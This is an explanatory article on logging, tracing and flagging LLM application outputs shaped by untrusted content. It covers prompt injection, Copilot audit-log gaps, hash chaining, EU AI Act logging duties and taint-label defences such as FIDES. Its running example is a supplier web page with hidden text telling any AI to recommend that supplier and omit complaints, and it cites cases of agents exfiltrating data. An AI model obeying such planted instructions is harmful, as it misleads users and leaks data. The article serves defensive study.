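# Monitoring LLM interactions and flagging outputs that may come from untrusted sources

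## What does it mean for an LLM's output to come from an untrusted source?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads and generates text. Software companies use LLMs to build applications such as chat assistants, email helpers, research tools and agents. Agents take actions through tools, such as sending a message, placing an order or running code, often over many steps. Many of these applications read web pages, emails and files that neither their makers nor their users wrote, and this material can shape what the model writes or does. Monitoring an LLM application means keeping a stored record, or log, of what the model read, wrote and did, and examining interactions for signs of trouble. Flagging means attaching a warning to an input, output or action that may be suspect.

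Two parties are entitled to give the model instructions: the operator, which is the organisation that runs and monitors the application, and the user, who gives the application a task and reads its output. Anything that reaches the model from anyone else is untrusted content, whether or not it is honest. An accurate product page is as untrusted as a fraudulent one, because the application cannot determine beforehand which it has fetched.

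### One text, several authors

A small firm might use an LLM as a purchasing assistant. An employee asks it to compare three packaging suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and recommend one. The operator has already written standing instructions (the system prompt), for instance to compare suppliers on price, delivery and reliability. The application fetches the suppliers' web pages and searches the employee's inbox for messages about them. It then joins the standing instructions, request, pages and emails end to end, converts the result into tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes, and feeds the model the whole sequence.

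Birch's page contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, which human visitors can't see. It instructs any AI model that reads the page to recommend Birch and leave out complaints. The inbox contains two emails from colleagues in the warehouse about late deliveries from Birch.

The model cannot reliably tell that the employee's request carries authority and the white paragraph does not. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) explains that LLMs are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they do so whether or not the instructions came from the operator. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted material, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form that asks for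 a name, and a poorly written program pastes the fragment into its own command and runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value to the database separately so that the database never executes the value. LLMs have no clean equivalent, a point that Respan (2026), a vendor of security testing for agents, attributes to the latest industry guidance.

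Developers can still label text by its source, either by wrapping each web page in markers or by using a message format that identifies who supplied each piece of text. This helps, but the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else, and the model follows them only because of a tendency learned in training, since no separate code enforces them. Willison adds that models do not behave identically every time and that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a warning in the system prompt that works in a hundred trials may fail in the next.

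A blanket rule against acting on anything in a web page would not work well either. If Cedar states on its page that orders above 500 boxes go through a separate form, the employee would want the assistant to take that into account. Some instructions in untrusted content are information about how to do the task, and the assistant has to judge what the user wants to tell them apart from the white paragraph.

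### Injected instructions and false statements

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it will follow them. In direct prompt injection, the person typing into the application supplies the manipulative text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, called the manipulated model a "confused deputy" in its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. In security, a confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate powers and misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The assistant has access to the employee's inbox, which Birch does not, and the white paragraph is an attempt to control what the assistant does with the complaints there.

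Injected text doesn't have to be visible or even readable to a human, as long as the model processes it. It also doesn't have to be malicious. In the next edition of the list, OWASP (2024) describes a company that puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI. An applicant, unaware of this, pastes the description into an LLM to polish a résumé and triggers the instruction.

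An untrusted source can also make an output wrong through false information alone, without hidden instructions. Suppose Birch's page had no hidden paragraph but falsely claimed that 98% of its deliveries arrive on time, and the assistant repeated the figure and recommended Birch. The untrusted source made the answer wrong, but the model still did what the employee asked, using bad evidence. OWASP's current list puts incorrect or misleading output in a separate category, misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes misinformation as output credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action. Its causes include invented facts, ambiguous requests and biased data.

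A monitor, which is any program or person that examines interactions for signs of trouble, can look for signs of an injected instruction, such as text addressed to a machine or a change in the model's behaviour after it read a page. A false delivery figure looks like any other figure, so a monitor can catch it only by comparing it with better evidence. A record of where the figure came from helps in both cases, because the employee can then judge how much to trust a supplier's claim about itself.

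Injection and misinformation overlap. A sentence such as "responsible buyers always choose Birch" contains no command, but it may influence a model much as a command would. One answer can also involve both, because injection describes the cause of a bad output while misinformation describes the output itself. For example, a comparison that omits complaints is misleading whether or not an injection caused the omission.

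### Three routes into the output

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool that audits agents' logs, separates three routes by which untrusted content, such as the white paragraph or anything else on Birch's page, can end up affecting the employee. It takes the terms "source" and "sink" from the analysis of ordinary software. A source is a point where untrusted content can enter, such as a web search, an email reader or a lookup in stored memory. A sink is a point where that content could do harm. The paper counts tools with security-relevant effects as sinks, such as those that send email or run code, but the recommendation on the employee's screen can also be one, since it may lead the employee to spend money.

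**Content carried over.** The simplest way for a source to affect an output is for the model to copy its content. Birch's page advertises "industry-leading reliability", and the comparison describes Birch as very reliable. The wording may change completely. In one of the paper's test cases, a hidden instruction on a web page asks an agent to include a confidential patient note in a research memo, and to rewrite the note in polished language instead of quoting it. A search for matching text would find nothing, although the memo keeps the note's meaning. Carried-over content is usually harmless. The employee wants Birch's prices in the comparison, and Birch's page is the natural place to get them.

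Untrusted content can also change what the model decides without appearing in the result. The assistant ranks Birch first, gives accurate prices for all three suppliers, and doesn't mention late deliveries, but its answer contains no words from the white paragraph. In the paper's example, a doctored search result states that all findings must be sent to an outside web address before any code runs. The agent would normally have run the code, but it calls a different tool and sends the data away. A reviewer can expose this kind of influence with a counterfactual test, which checks whether the assistant would have done the same if the page had contained neutral text. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a reviewer can check an added claim but would only discover the missing complaints by going back to the inbox.

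**Memory reused later.** Many assistants save notes for later sessions. Suppose this one stores the line "Birch is the preferred supplier" after the comparison. A month later the employee asks it to reorder packaging, and it picks Birch because of that note, without opening Birch's page. Cai and colleagues describe a similar delay, in which an agent stores a confidential financial forecast in one session and the figures appear in a report it drafts three days later. Anyone who inspected only the later session would see a routine lookup in the assistant's own memory. This route can combine with the other two, since an answer can quote a saved note, or the note can influence a choice without being mentioned. One stored injection can also affect every later session that reads it.

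An operator therefore learns little from being told only that an output came from an untrusted source. Every useful answer from the purchasing assistant depends on web pages and emails that outsiders wrote, and the warehouse complaints are untrusted content too. The operator needs to know which source affected which part of the output, by what route, and whether the user would have wanted it to.

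### OWASP's advice and what became of it

Version 1.1 of OWASP's list, dated 16 October 2023, includes advice to mark doubtful outputs for the user. Nearly 500 experts worked on the project, and its contributors voted to narrow 43 proposed threats to ten, ranking prompt injection first. There is no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model, according to OWASP, so the entry lists five measures to limit the damage. One is to treat the model as an untrusted user, which includes the instruction to "Highlight potentially untrustworthy responses visually to the user." Another is to check inputs and outputs by hand periodically. OWASP calls this "not a mitigation", meaning that it doesn't stop attacks, but it can give developers the data they need to find and fix weaknesses.

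OWASP explained the need for visual marks in the sentence just before that instruction, warning that a compromised model can act as a "man-in-the-middle" between the application and the user. In network security, the phrase describes an attacker who sits between two parties and alters the messages they exchange. Here, the employee reads the model's account of Birch's page and the old emails instead of the originals, and the model can leave out the complaints. Approval steps have the same weakness when the model writes the description of an order, because the employee relies on that description when deciding whether to approve it.

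A warning about the model's output should therefore not depend on the model. Asking the assistant whether any page tried to influence it means relying on the component whose output is in doubt. Ordinary program code can record that the application fetched Birch's page and show a mark on the screen regardless of what the model writes.

OWASP did not specify how a developer should decide which responses are "potentially untrustworthy". If the phrase covers every response that draws on outside content, the purchasing assistant must mark every comparison it produces. If it covers only responses that show signs of manipulation, the developer first needs a way to detect manipulation.

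OWASP soon rewrote this advice when it revised the measures in the prompt injection entry for its 2025 edition, published in November 2024.

| Measure in the prompt injection entry | Version 1.1 (2023) | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight doubtful responses to the user | Yes | Dropped |
| Warning that the model may hide information from the user | Yes | Dropped |
| Periodic manual checks of inputs and outputs | Yes, as "not a mitigation" | Dropped |
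| Separate and label untrusted content | Yes | Kept |
| Human approval for risky actions | Yes | Kept |
| Minimal access rights for the model | Yes | Kept |
| Fixed output formats, with source citations, that code can verify | No | Added |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | No | Added |
| Regular simulated attacks | No | Added |

OWASP still recommends labelling, but the label is now meant for the model. OWASP asks developers to "clearly denote untrusted content" to limit its influence on the prompt. The request for source citations comes closest to a label for the user. A citation would let the employee see that a claim about Birch's reliability came from Birch, but it wouldn't reveal a complaint that the model left out.

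OWASP (2026) released another edition in August 2026. Prompt injection remained first despite few recorded incidents, and the new edition put more emphasis on containment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP now tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the aim of building systems so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks." For monitoring, OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, recommends logging inputs, outputs and system behaviour, both to detect possible attacks and to reconstruct them afterwards.

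### Recording, tracing, detecting and showing

An operator who wants to follow the 2023 instruction to highlight untrustworthy responses has four jobs. Recording means storing what the assistant read, wrote and did, including Birch's page as the application fetched it, with its white paragraph. Tracing means working out which inputs an output depended on, for example that the recommendation depended on Birch's page and the warehouse emails had no effect on it. Detecting means judging whether an interaction looks like an attack. Tracing cannot settle this, because Alder's and Cedar's pages also influenced the comparison, and did so legitimately. Showing means presenting the result so that the employee notices and understands it before placing the order.

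These jobs can fail independently. A scanner might recognise the white paragraph as an injection even though the model ignored it and gave a fair comparison. A trace might correctly link the recommendation to Birch's page while nobody thinks to ask why the complaints are missing. If the log kept only the final answer, an investigator who later learns of the late deliveries cannot find out whether the page, the model or the employee's wording was the cause.

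## What should be logged?

A log should let someone work out later what the model read, what it wrote and what the application did. Suppose a manager learns in March that Birch has missed three deliveries, and asks why the assistant's comparison in January left out the warehouse's complaints. By then Birch may have rewritten its page, a colleague may have deleted the emails, and the LLM's provider may have replaced the model with a newer version, so the manager may have only what the application saved in January.

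### One comparison, step by step

The first entry records the employee's request word for word, along with the time and the employee's account. It also includes an identifier that every later entry for that request repeats, because the manager can't reliably match entries by time when two employees use the assistant at once. Operators revise their standing instructions, so the entry should also name the version in force at the time.

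The assistant then fetches the three suppliers' pages and searches the inbox. For each document, the application should store the address, the time, a copy of the content and a hash. A hash is a short string calculated from the content. The same content always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. If the hash of Birch's page in March differs from the one in the log, the page has changed. Nobody can rebuild the page from its hash, so the copy is still necessary.

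The copy should include the page's original code as well as the text that the application extracted from it. Extraction usually strips out colours, so the white paragraph would look like any other in the extracted text, and the manager couldn't tell that Birch had hidden it from human visitors. For the inbox, the log should include the search words and results. These would show whether the warehouse emails are missing from the comparison simply because the search never found them.

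The log should also hold the assembled prompt, which is the exact text the model received, because the application may have cut long fetched pages or dropped old messages to fit the model's input limit. It should record the model's name, version and settings, along with the original answer, since a rerun with the same prompt and settings may give a different one.

The log should record the arguments and result of every tool call. Arguments are the values that the model fills in, such as a search phrase, the recipient of an email or the quantity on an order. The log should also record each note saved to memory, the session that wrote it, and every later session that used it. If the assistant reorders from Birch in February because of a saved note, the manager can then trace the note to the January session that wrote it. Finally, the log should include the answer exactly as the employee saw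 it, any flags, and what the employee did next.

Ordinary program code should write all of these entries, since the model's own account of its work could leave out the complaints too.

A shortened record of the comparison could look like this:

```
interaction    2041
time, user     12 January, 09:14, employee 17
instructions   purchasing, version 6
model          example model, version 3.2
request        Compare Alder, Birch and Cedar and recommend one
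read 1         Birch packaging page | origin: web | hash 9f3a | copy 881
tool call      search inbox, words: "Birch delivery" | 2 results
read 2         message 5512 | origin: email | hash 41c7 | copy 882
read 3         message 5518 | origin: email | hash d06b | copy 883
prompt         hash b20e | copy 885 | nothing cut
memory write   note 77: "Birch is the preferred supplier"
output         hash 7e15 | copy 886
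flag           read 1 contains text hidden from human readers
```

The manager can see from this that both complaints reached the model and that the application cut nothing from the prompt, so the model itself left them out. The flag on Birch's page suggests that the hidden text caused the omission, but establishing that takes a counterfactual test.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes common field names and structures so that shared tools can read logs from different operators. Its conventions for generative AI record a session as timed entries called spans, with separate spans for the agent's run, each model call and each tool call. Standard fields hold the model that the application requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens and the name of each tool. Under the conventions as they stood in 2025, recording software was supposed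 to omit the text of prompts and answers unless the operator turned it on. An operator who installs a compatible tool and keeps the default settings may therefore get a precise timeline without that text, including the white paragraph.

### Evidence at each of eight stages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller scheme in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They argue that deployed LLM applications need the kind of continuous monitoring and incident response used in ordinary computer security. Their scheme covers fourteen kinds of threat and splits an interaction into eight stages, plus a side stage, 3*, in which the model draws on stored documents and memory. Stages 3 to 5 can repeat many times within one task. The table lists the evidence they assign to prompt injection.

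| Stage | What happens | Evidence of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends a request | Text of the request |
| 2 | The application asks which tools are available | Format and wording of the reply |
| 3 | The application sends the model a combined prompt | Text of the prompt, and where outside content sits in it |
| 3* | The model draws on stored documents and memory | Each document's identifier, address, search rank, hash, author, age and text |
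| 4 | The model plans its tool calls | None |
| 5 | The application runs the tools | Format, length and wording of the results |
| 6 | The application assembles the final prompt | Where outside content sits in it |
| 7 | The model writes its final response | None |
| 8 | The application delivers the response | None |

Each logged item supports a particular check. Operators can use hashes to detect changes to a stored document, and identifiers to notice when the same document keeps turning up in sessions that went wrong. The expected format lets them flag a sentence in a field meant to hold "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues record the position of outside content because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end of a long prompt.

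Zhang and colleagues discuss memory under a separate threat, the gradual manipulation of responses. They propose logging every write to memory with its author and a hash of its value, and tagging each response with the memory entries the model used. In their example, a medical agent stores a falsified patient record and later bases a dosage recommendation on it. The agent's reasoning looks sound at that point, so only the record's history would expose the problem.

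The scheme comes from a position paper that gives no detection or false alarm rate for prompt injection, so the table is a sensible list of things to log but doesn't show that checking them catches attacks. One check also rests on a doubtful assumption. Zhang and colleagues treat commands in a tool's result as a strong sign of tampering because tools should return structured data. But inbox searches return messages, which can contain ordinary commands such as a colleague's "please send the revised quote by Friday". Cedar's page, which tells large customers to use a separate form, would trigger the same check.

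The table's empty rows matter more for an investigation. For prompt injection, the scheme collects nothing from the model's plans or final response, where an attack takes effect. An investigator using a log built only from the table could prove that Birch's page contained an injection, but couldn't tell whether the assistant obeyed it. An operator should also log the planned tool calls and the final response.

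### What Microsoft's Copilot log contains

The audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, is a good example of what a deployed product records. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system creates a record whenever someone uses Copilot in an organisation that has auditing switched on. The record includes the user, the time, the program in which they used Copilot, and the model's name and version. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to answer. The entry for each item can include its name, address and confidentiality label, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it.

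Each item can also have a yes-or-no field called XPIADetected, which shows whether Microsoft's software detected a "cross prompt injection attack" (XPIA) in that item. This is Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. A separate field marks messages in which the user apparently tried to get around the model's rules. In a post about its security tools, Microsoft says that analysts can search for both values, and that a detection in SharePoint, its document store, comes with a reference to the malicious file. If the firm had used Copilot and saved Birch's brochure in SharePoint, an analyst could identify the brochure from one flagged session and then look for everyone else whose sessions had opened it.

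The value records only whether the detector found an injected instruction, not whether one was present or whether Copilot followed it. Web pages are harder to trace than files. When Copilot searches the web, the record contains the marker "BingWebSearch", which shows that a search took place but not which page supplied the white paragraph. Microsoft's list of common fields also has no hash of a file's contents, so an analyst who opens the brochure weeks later has to check separately whether someone has edited it since.

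Copilot's audit log gives each message an identifier and records whether it is a prompt or a response, but does not include the text. Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June to help investigators reconstruct Copilot activity, which states that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text" (quoted in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*). For the text, the playbook directs investigators to two other Microsoft products, one for legal searches and one for overseeing how staff use AI. Lepakshi (2025), in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, describes the same limit in the table that security analysts usually search, which works well for spotting patterns across users but poorly for a deep investigation.

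An investigator with only the audit log can tell that an employee used Copilot at 09:14 and that it opened two warehouse emails. To find out that the answer omitted the complaints, the investigator needs the message text, which may require different permissions and may already have been deleted.

### Records that were missing

An investigator also has to know whether the log is complete. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman disclosed a flaw in Copilot's audit records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that Copilot could open a SharePoint file and use its contents while the audit event left out the file's name. A search for everyone who had used a confidential document would have missed those sessions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes the access as leaving no log entry at all, but the first account is more specific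 about what was missing.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found that the audit record listed the files. Korman wrote in Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* that Microsoft had told him on 14 August it had no plans to disclose the problem. He objected because ordinary use could trigger the flaw by accident, so any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log without knowing it. Even after the fix, someone investigating a leak from July 2025 can't treat a file's absence from the log as proof that Copilot didn't read it.

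A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four kinds of administrative action that Microsoft's documentation described as logged. These were changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. Copilot would not have created interaction records for the anonymous conversations either, because it creates them only for logged-in users.

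Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025. Datadog Security Labs found in later tests that two of them, the changes to login and to conversation logging, again appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog Security Labs found the gap with a test that any operator can repeat. Its researchers created an agent, carried out each action listed in the documentation, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and compared the log with what they had done. Zhang and colleagues suggest running a similar check continuously, using software to compare the events an application sent with those the log received. Neither test would have caught Copilot's missing file names unless the tester also checked the contents of each record.

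### Detecting later changes

A complete record can still change after the application writes it. An intruder, or an employee with something to hide, might delete the entry for Birch's page or edit the saved answer. Operators can make such changes visible by chaining hashes. For each new record $r_n$, the software calculates

$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_{n-1}$ is the hash stored with the record before. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone edits record 40 of 100, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash from 41 to 100 when an auditor recalculates them. Removing a record from the middle or swapping two records breaks the chain in the same way.

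An attacker who controls the whole log can edit a record and recalculate all the later hashes, which leaves a consistent chain. Deleting the last few records also leaves a valid chain. The usual remedy is to copy the latest hash at regular intervals to a place that the log's administrators can't alter, such as another organisation's server. An auditor then checks the chain against the outside copy. Records written since the last copy can still be changed without detection, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

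Chaining protects only what the application wrote. If Copilot's August 2025 records had been chained, the chain would have preserved events with no file names.

### Privacy, retention and the law

The record of a single comparison contains the employee's exact words, two colleagues' emails and whatever else the inbox search returned. A company-wide log of such records gathers in one place material that used to sit behind separate permissions. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says that Microsoft deliberately leaves message text out of the general audit log for privacy and security, just as it leaves out the bodies of emails.

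Detailed records also create legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the log shows Copilot opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

A workable compromise is to split the log in two. The general part holds times, identifiers, document addresses, flags and a hash of each text, and many analysts can search it. The text itself goes into a restricted store with a shorter retention period, which investigators can open only for a stated reason. The hashes link the two parts. If the chain covers the hashes and not the text, the operator can delete an email from the store and the chain will still verify. However, a plain hash can reveal a short text, because anyone who suspects that a message was "yes" can hash that word and compare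 the result with the logged hash. Operators should therefore mix a secret key into the hashes of short or sensitive items.

Deleting logged data makes some questions impossible to answer later. If the firm erases message text after 30 days, the manager in March will know that the assistant read two warehouse emails in January but may not be able to find out what they said.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or market such systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and also requires them to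 monitor how the systems operate. Both minimums apply unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. For the second group, the amended act allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product-safety law gives equal protection. An assistant that screens job applications would normally be high-risk under Annex III, but one that compares packaging suppliers probably would not be, so its operator would decide what to log.

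Article 12 of the EU AI Act barely specifies what logs must contain. Its only detailed list is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved pages or tool calls. Technical standards could fill in the detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

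*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors does not satisfy the article when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to nominal human oversight. For example, the purchasing log can show that the employee approved an order 4 seconds after the comparison appeared, which suggests that nobody read it carefully, but only if the operator thought to record both times.

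### Attacks preserved in the log

Saving Birch's page also saves the white paragraph. If the operator later asks an LLM to search or summarise the logs, that model will read the paragraph too and, like the first model, it can't reliably separate instructions from data. Companies already use LLMs for this kind of work. Microsoft's documentation, for example, describes analysts asking Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams, to investigate an alert and summarise what happened. A developer may be inclined to trust the paragraph because it is now in the operator's own database, but Birch still wrote it, and a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed it since it was saved.

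An instruction could do more damage the second time, when a model reads it while reviewing logs. That model may see every employee's sessions, and a person may rely on its summaries to choose which incidents to look at. An instruction to leave out complaints about Birch could then keep them out of the incident report as well as the comparison.

False data in a log can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker can report false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, which can lead the agent to recommend the malicious one to later users.

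An operator can reduce these risks by using ordinary code for counting and searching, and by giving the model untrusted text only when the task requires it, with the origin field still attached. The model that reads the logs shouldn't be able to send messages or change records, and a person should open the saved original before closing a case. A flag should point to the stored copy of a suspicious passage rather than quote it, because a quote would expose the next model that reads the flag to the same text.

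## How can untrusted content be labelled as it moves through the system?

In the January log, Birch's page has an origin field, "web". Just after reading that page, the model wrote a note, "Birch is the preferred supplier", which the assistant saved without an origin field. Taint labels prevent this omission by tagging data that comes from an untrusted source. Ordinary program code then copies the tag to whatever the application makes from that data.

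### One untrusted input is enough

In the simplest scheme, every piece of data has a trust level of 1 (trusted) or 0 (untrusted). Text from the operator and the user starts at 1, and everything else starts at 0. If the application makes an item $y$ from inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the item takes the lowest level among them:

$t(y) = \min(t(x_1), \ldots, t(x_n))$

The table follows a simplified version of the comparison, in which the assistant opens only Birch's page before it searches the inbox.

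| Step | Item | Made from | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions | Operator's text | 1 |
| 2 | Request to compare suppliers | Employee's text | 1 |
| 3 | Call that fetches Birch's page | Steps 1–2 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| 4 | Birch's page | The web | 0 |
| 5 | Search words for the inbox | Steps 1–4 | min(1, 1, 1, 0) = 0 |
| 6 | Warehouse emails | Colleagues' text | 0 |
| 7 | Comparison | Steps 1–6 | 0 |
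| 8 | Saved note | Steps 1–7 | 0 |
| 9 | Order in February | New request (1) and saved note (0) | min(1, 0) = 0 |

The operator can now attach a rule to a sink, such as running the ordering tool only when the call has level 1. In February the code would stop the order, even though nobody opened Birch's page in that session. This works only if the memory store keeps the label with the note.

Labels can also hold more than a single digit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list everyone who could have written an item, or everyone who may read it. Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where the data may go. When a program combines items, it takes the union of the writers and the intersection of the readers:

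$W(y) = W(x_1) \cup \ldots \cup W(x_n) \qquad R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \ldots \cap R(x_n)$

Anyone may read Birch's page, but suppose only the firm's staff may read the warehouse emails. Then only staff may read the comparison, so a rule on the email tool could stop the assistant from sending it to Birch. The comparison's list of writers would name Birch, which is more useful to an investigator than the label "untrusted" alone.

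### When every output gets the same label

The model reads the whole conversation before each answer, and the application can't easily determine which parts affected the result. The cautious approach is to treat every answer as if it drew on the whole conversation. Once Birch's page is in the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards has level 0. If the employee then asks for the price of 40 boxes at £12 each, the answer gets the same label as the comparison.

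This makes the label useless as a flag. Suppose the assistant writes a thousand comparisons in a year and hidden text distorts five of them. The cautious rule marks all thousand, so it misses no attack but doesn't help anyone find the five. The problem grows over time, because each saved note lowers the level of any later session that reads it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "label creep" and warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for removing labels.

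Costa and colleagues tested the cautious rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, along with attacks that place instructions in the emails, files and other data that the agent reads. They applied the rule to an ordinary agent and blocked any tool call that broke a security policy. Even with no attack under way, the share of Slack tasks the agent completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, and the share of banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. The share of travel tasks hardly fell, because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as no confidential data leaked.

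One way to limit label creep is to label an answer using only the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the subset of messages that influenced an answer, runs the model again on that subset alone, and labels the new answer based on those messages. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also presents influence-based labelling as a remedy. This approach would restore level 1 to the price calculation, which needs nothing from Birch's page, but not to the comparison, because an honest comparison depends on the suppliers' pages too.

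### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the model that acts

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so the conversation's trust level doesn't drop. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, ordinary code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

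With FIDES, the purchasing comparison might run as follows.

1. The main model reads the employee's request and asks for the three suppliers' pages. The code stores them as variables, so the white paragraph never enters the conversation.
2. The main model searches the inbox. The code hides the text of the emails but can leave trusted fields visible, such as a date that the mail system generated.
3. The main model sends the variables to a second, restricted model with the question "Compare these suppliers on price, delivery and reliability." The restricted model has no tools, so it can't send or order anything.
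4. The code stores the restricted model's answer in a new variable with level 0 and displays it to the employee.

The main model's context still contains no untrusted content, so if the employee now asks the model to book a meeting about packaging, it can do so without breaking the policy.

The restricted model still read the white paragraph, however, and may have followed its instructions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of an email that tells the restricted model to produce an empty summary. Their policies check tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless, but in the purchasing assistant's case the harm is in the reply. FIDES would stop Birch's page from triggering an email to an outsider, but the employee could still receive a comparison that omits the warehouse complaints.

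FIDES also labels each argument of a tool call separately. The developer of a messaging tool can require a trusted recipient while allowing the message to contain text from the web. On an order form, the quantity and delivery address could come from the employee and have level 1, while the supplier's name comes from the comparison and has level 0. If the operator required level 1 for the supplier too, the employee would have to name it.

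Sometimes the main model needs information about the hidden text before it can choose the next step. FIDES lets it query the restricted model with a question that has a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Software restricts the reply to "yes" or "no", and the label records this restriction. A policy can then allow the reply to be used in a consequential action, on the grounds that a single yes or no has no room for an injected instruction. This argument is reasonable for most injections, but it is weak when the attacker cares about the answer itself. If the question is which of three suppliers to choose, an injection on one supplier's page can succeed just by making the restricted model answer with that supplier's name.

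Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policy. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding policy enforcement reduced it to zero. Enforcing the policy on the ordinary agent, without hiding text, also stopped every attack, so the security came from enforcement. In tests without attacks, hiding the text let the agent complete some tasks that enforcement alone had blocked.

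| Agent (GPT-4o, no attack) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed half of the tasks. The ordinary agent completed 42% under the same policy and 84% with no protection. A stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, used the variables better and raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

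The figure of zero attacks depends on two choices. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so the result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, partly because FIDES doesn't try to prevent injections that change only the text and not the agent's actions. Birch's attack on the comparison would be an injection of this kind.

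In many of the tasks that FIDES fails, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file lowers the trust level, and the policy then blocks the payment. The label is the same whether the file holds a genuine bill or a forged one. The purchasing assistant would have the same problem with Cedar's separate order form.

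FIDES also fails some tasks because it lacks better labels. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to find a password reset link in the inbox but couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. The agent completed another task for a poor reason. It had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it did so after seeing one large amount, without reading the payment's hidden description.

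FIDES tracks data from one step to the next but does not track what the choice of steps can reveal. If the assistant contacts Cedar only when an email mentions late deliveries, Cedar might infer the complaint from the contact alone. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid too many ordinary actions. Cai and colleagues report that their log-auditing tool was much better than FIDES at finding paths from source to sink.

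### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading anything

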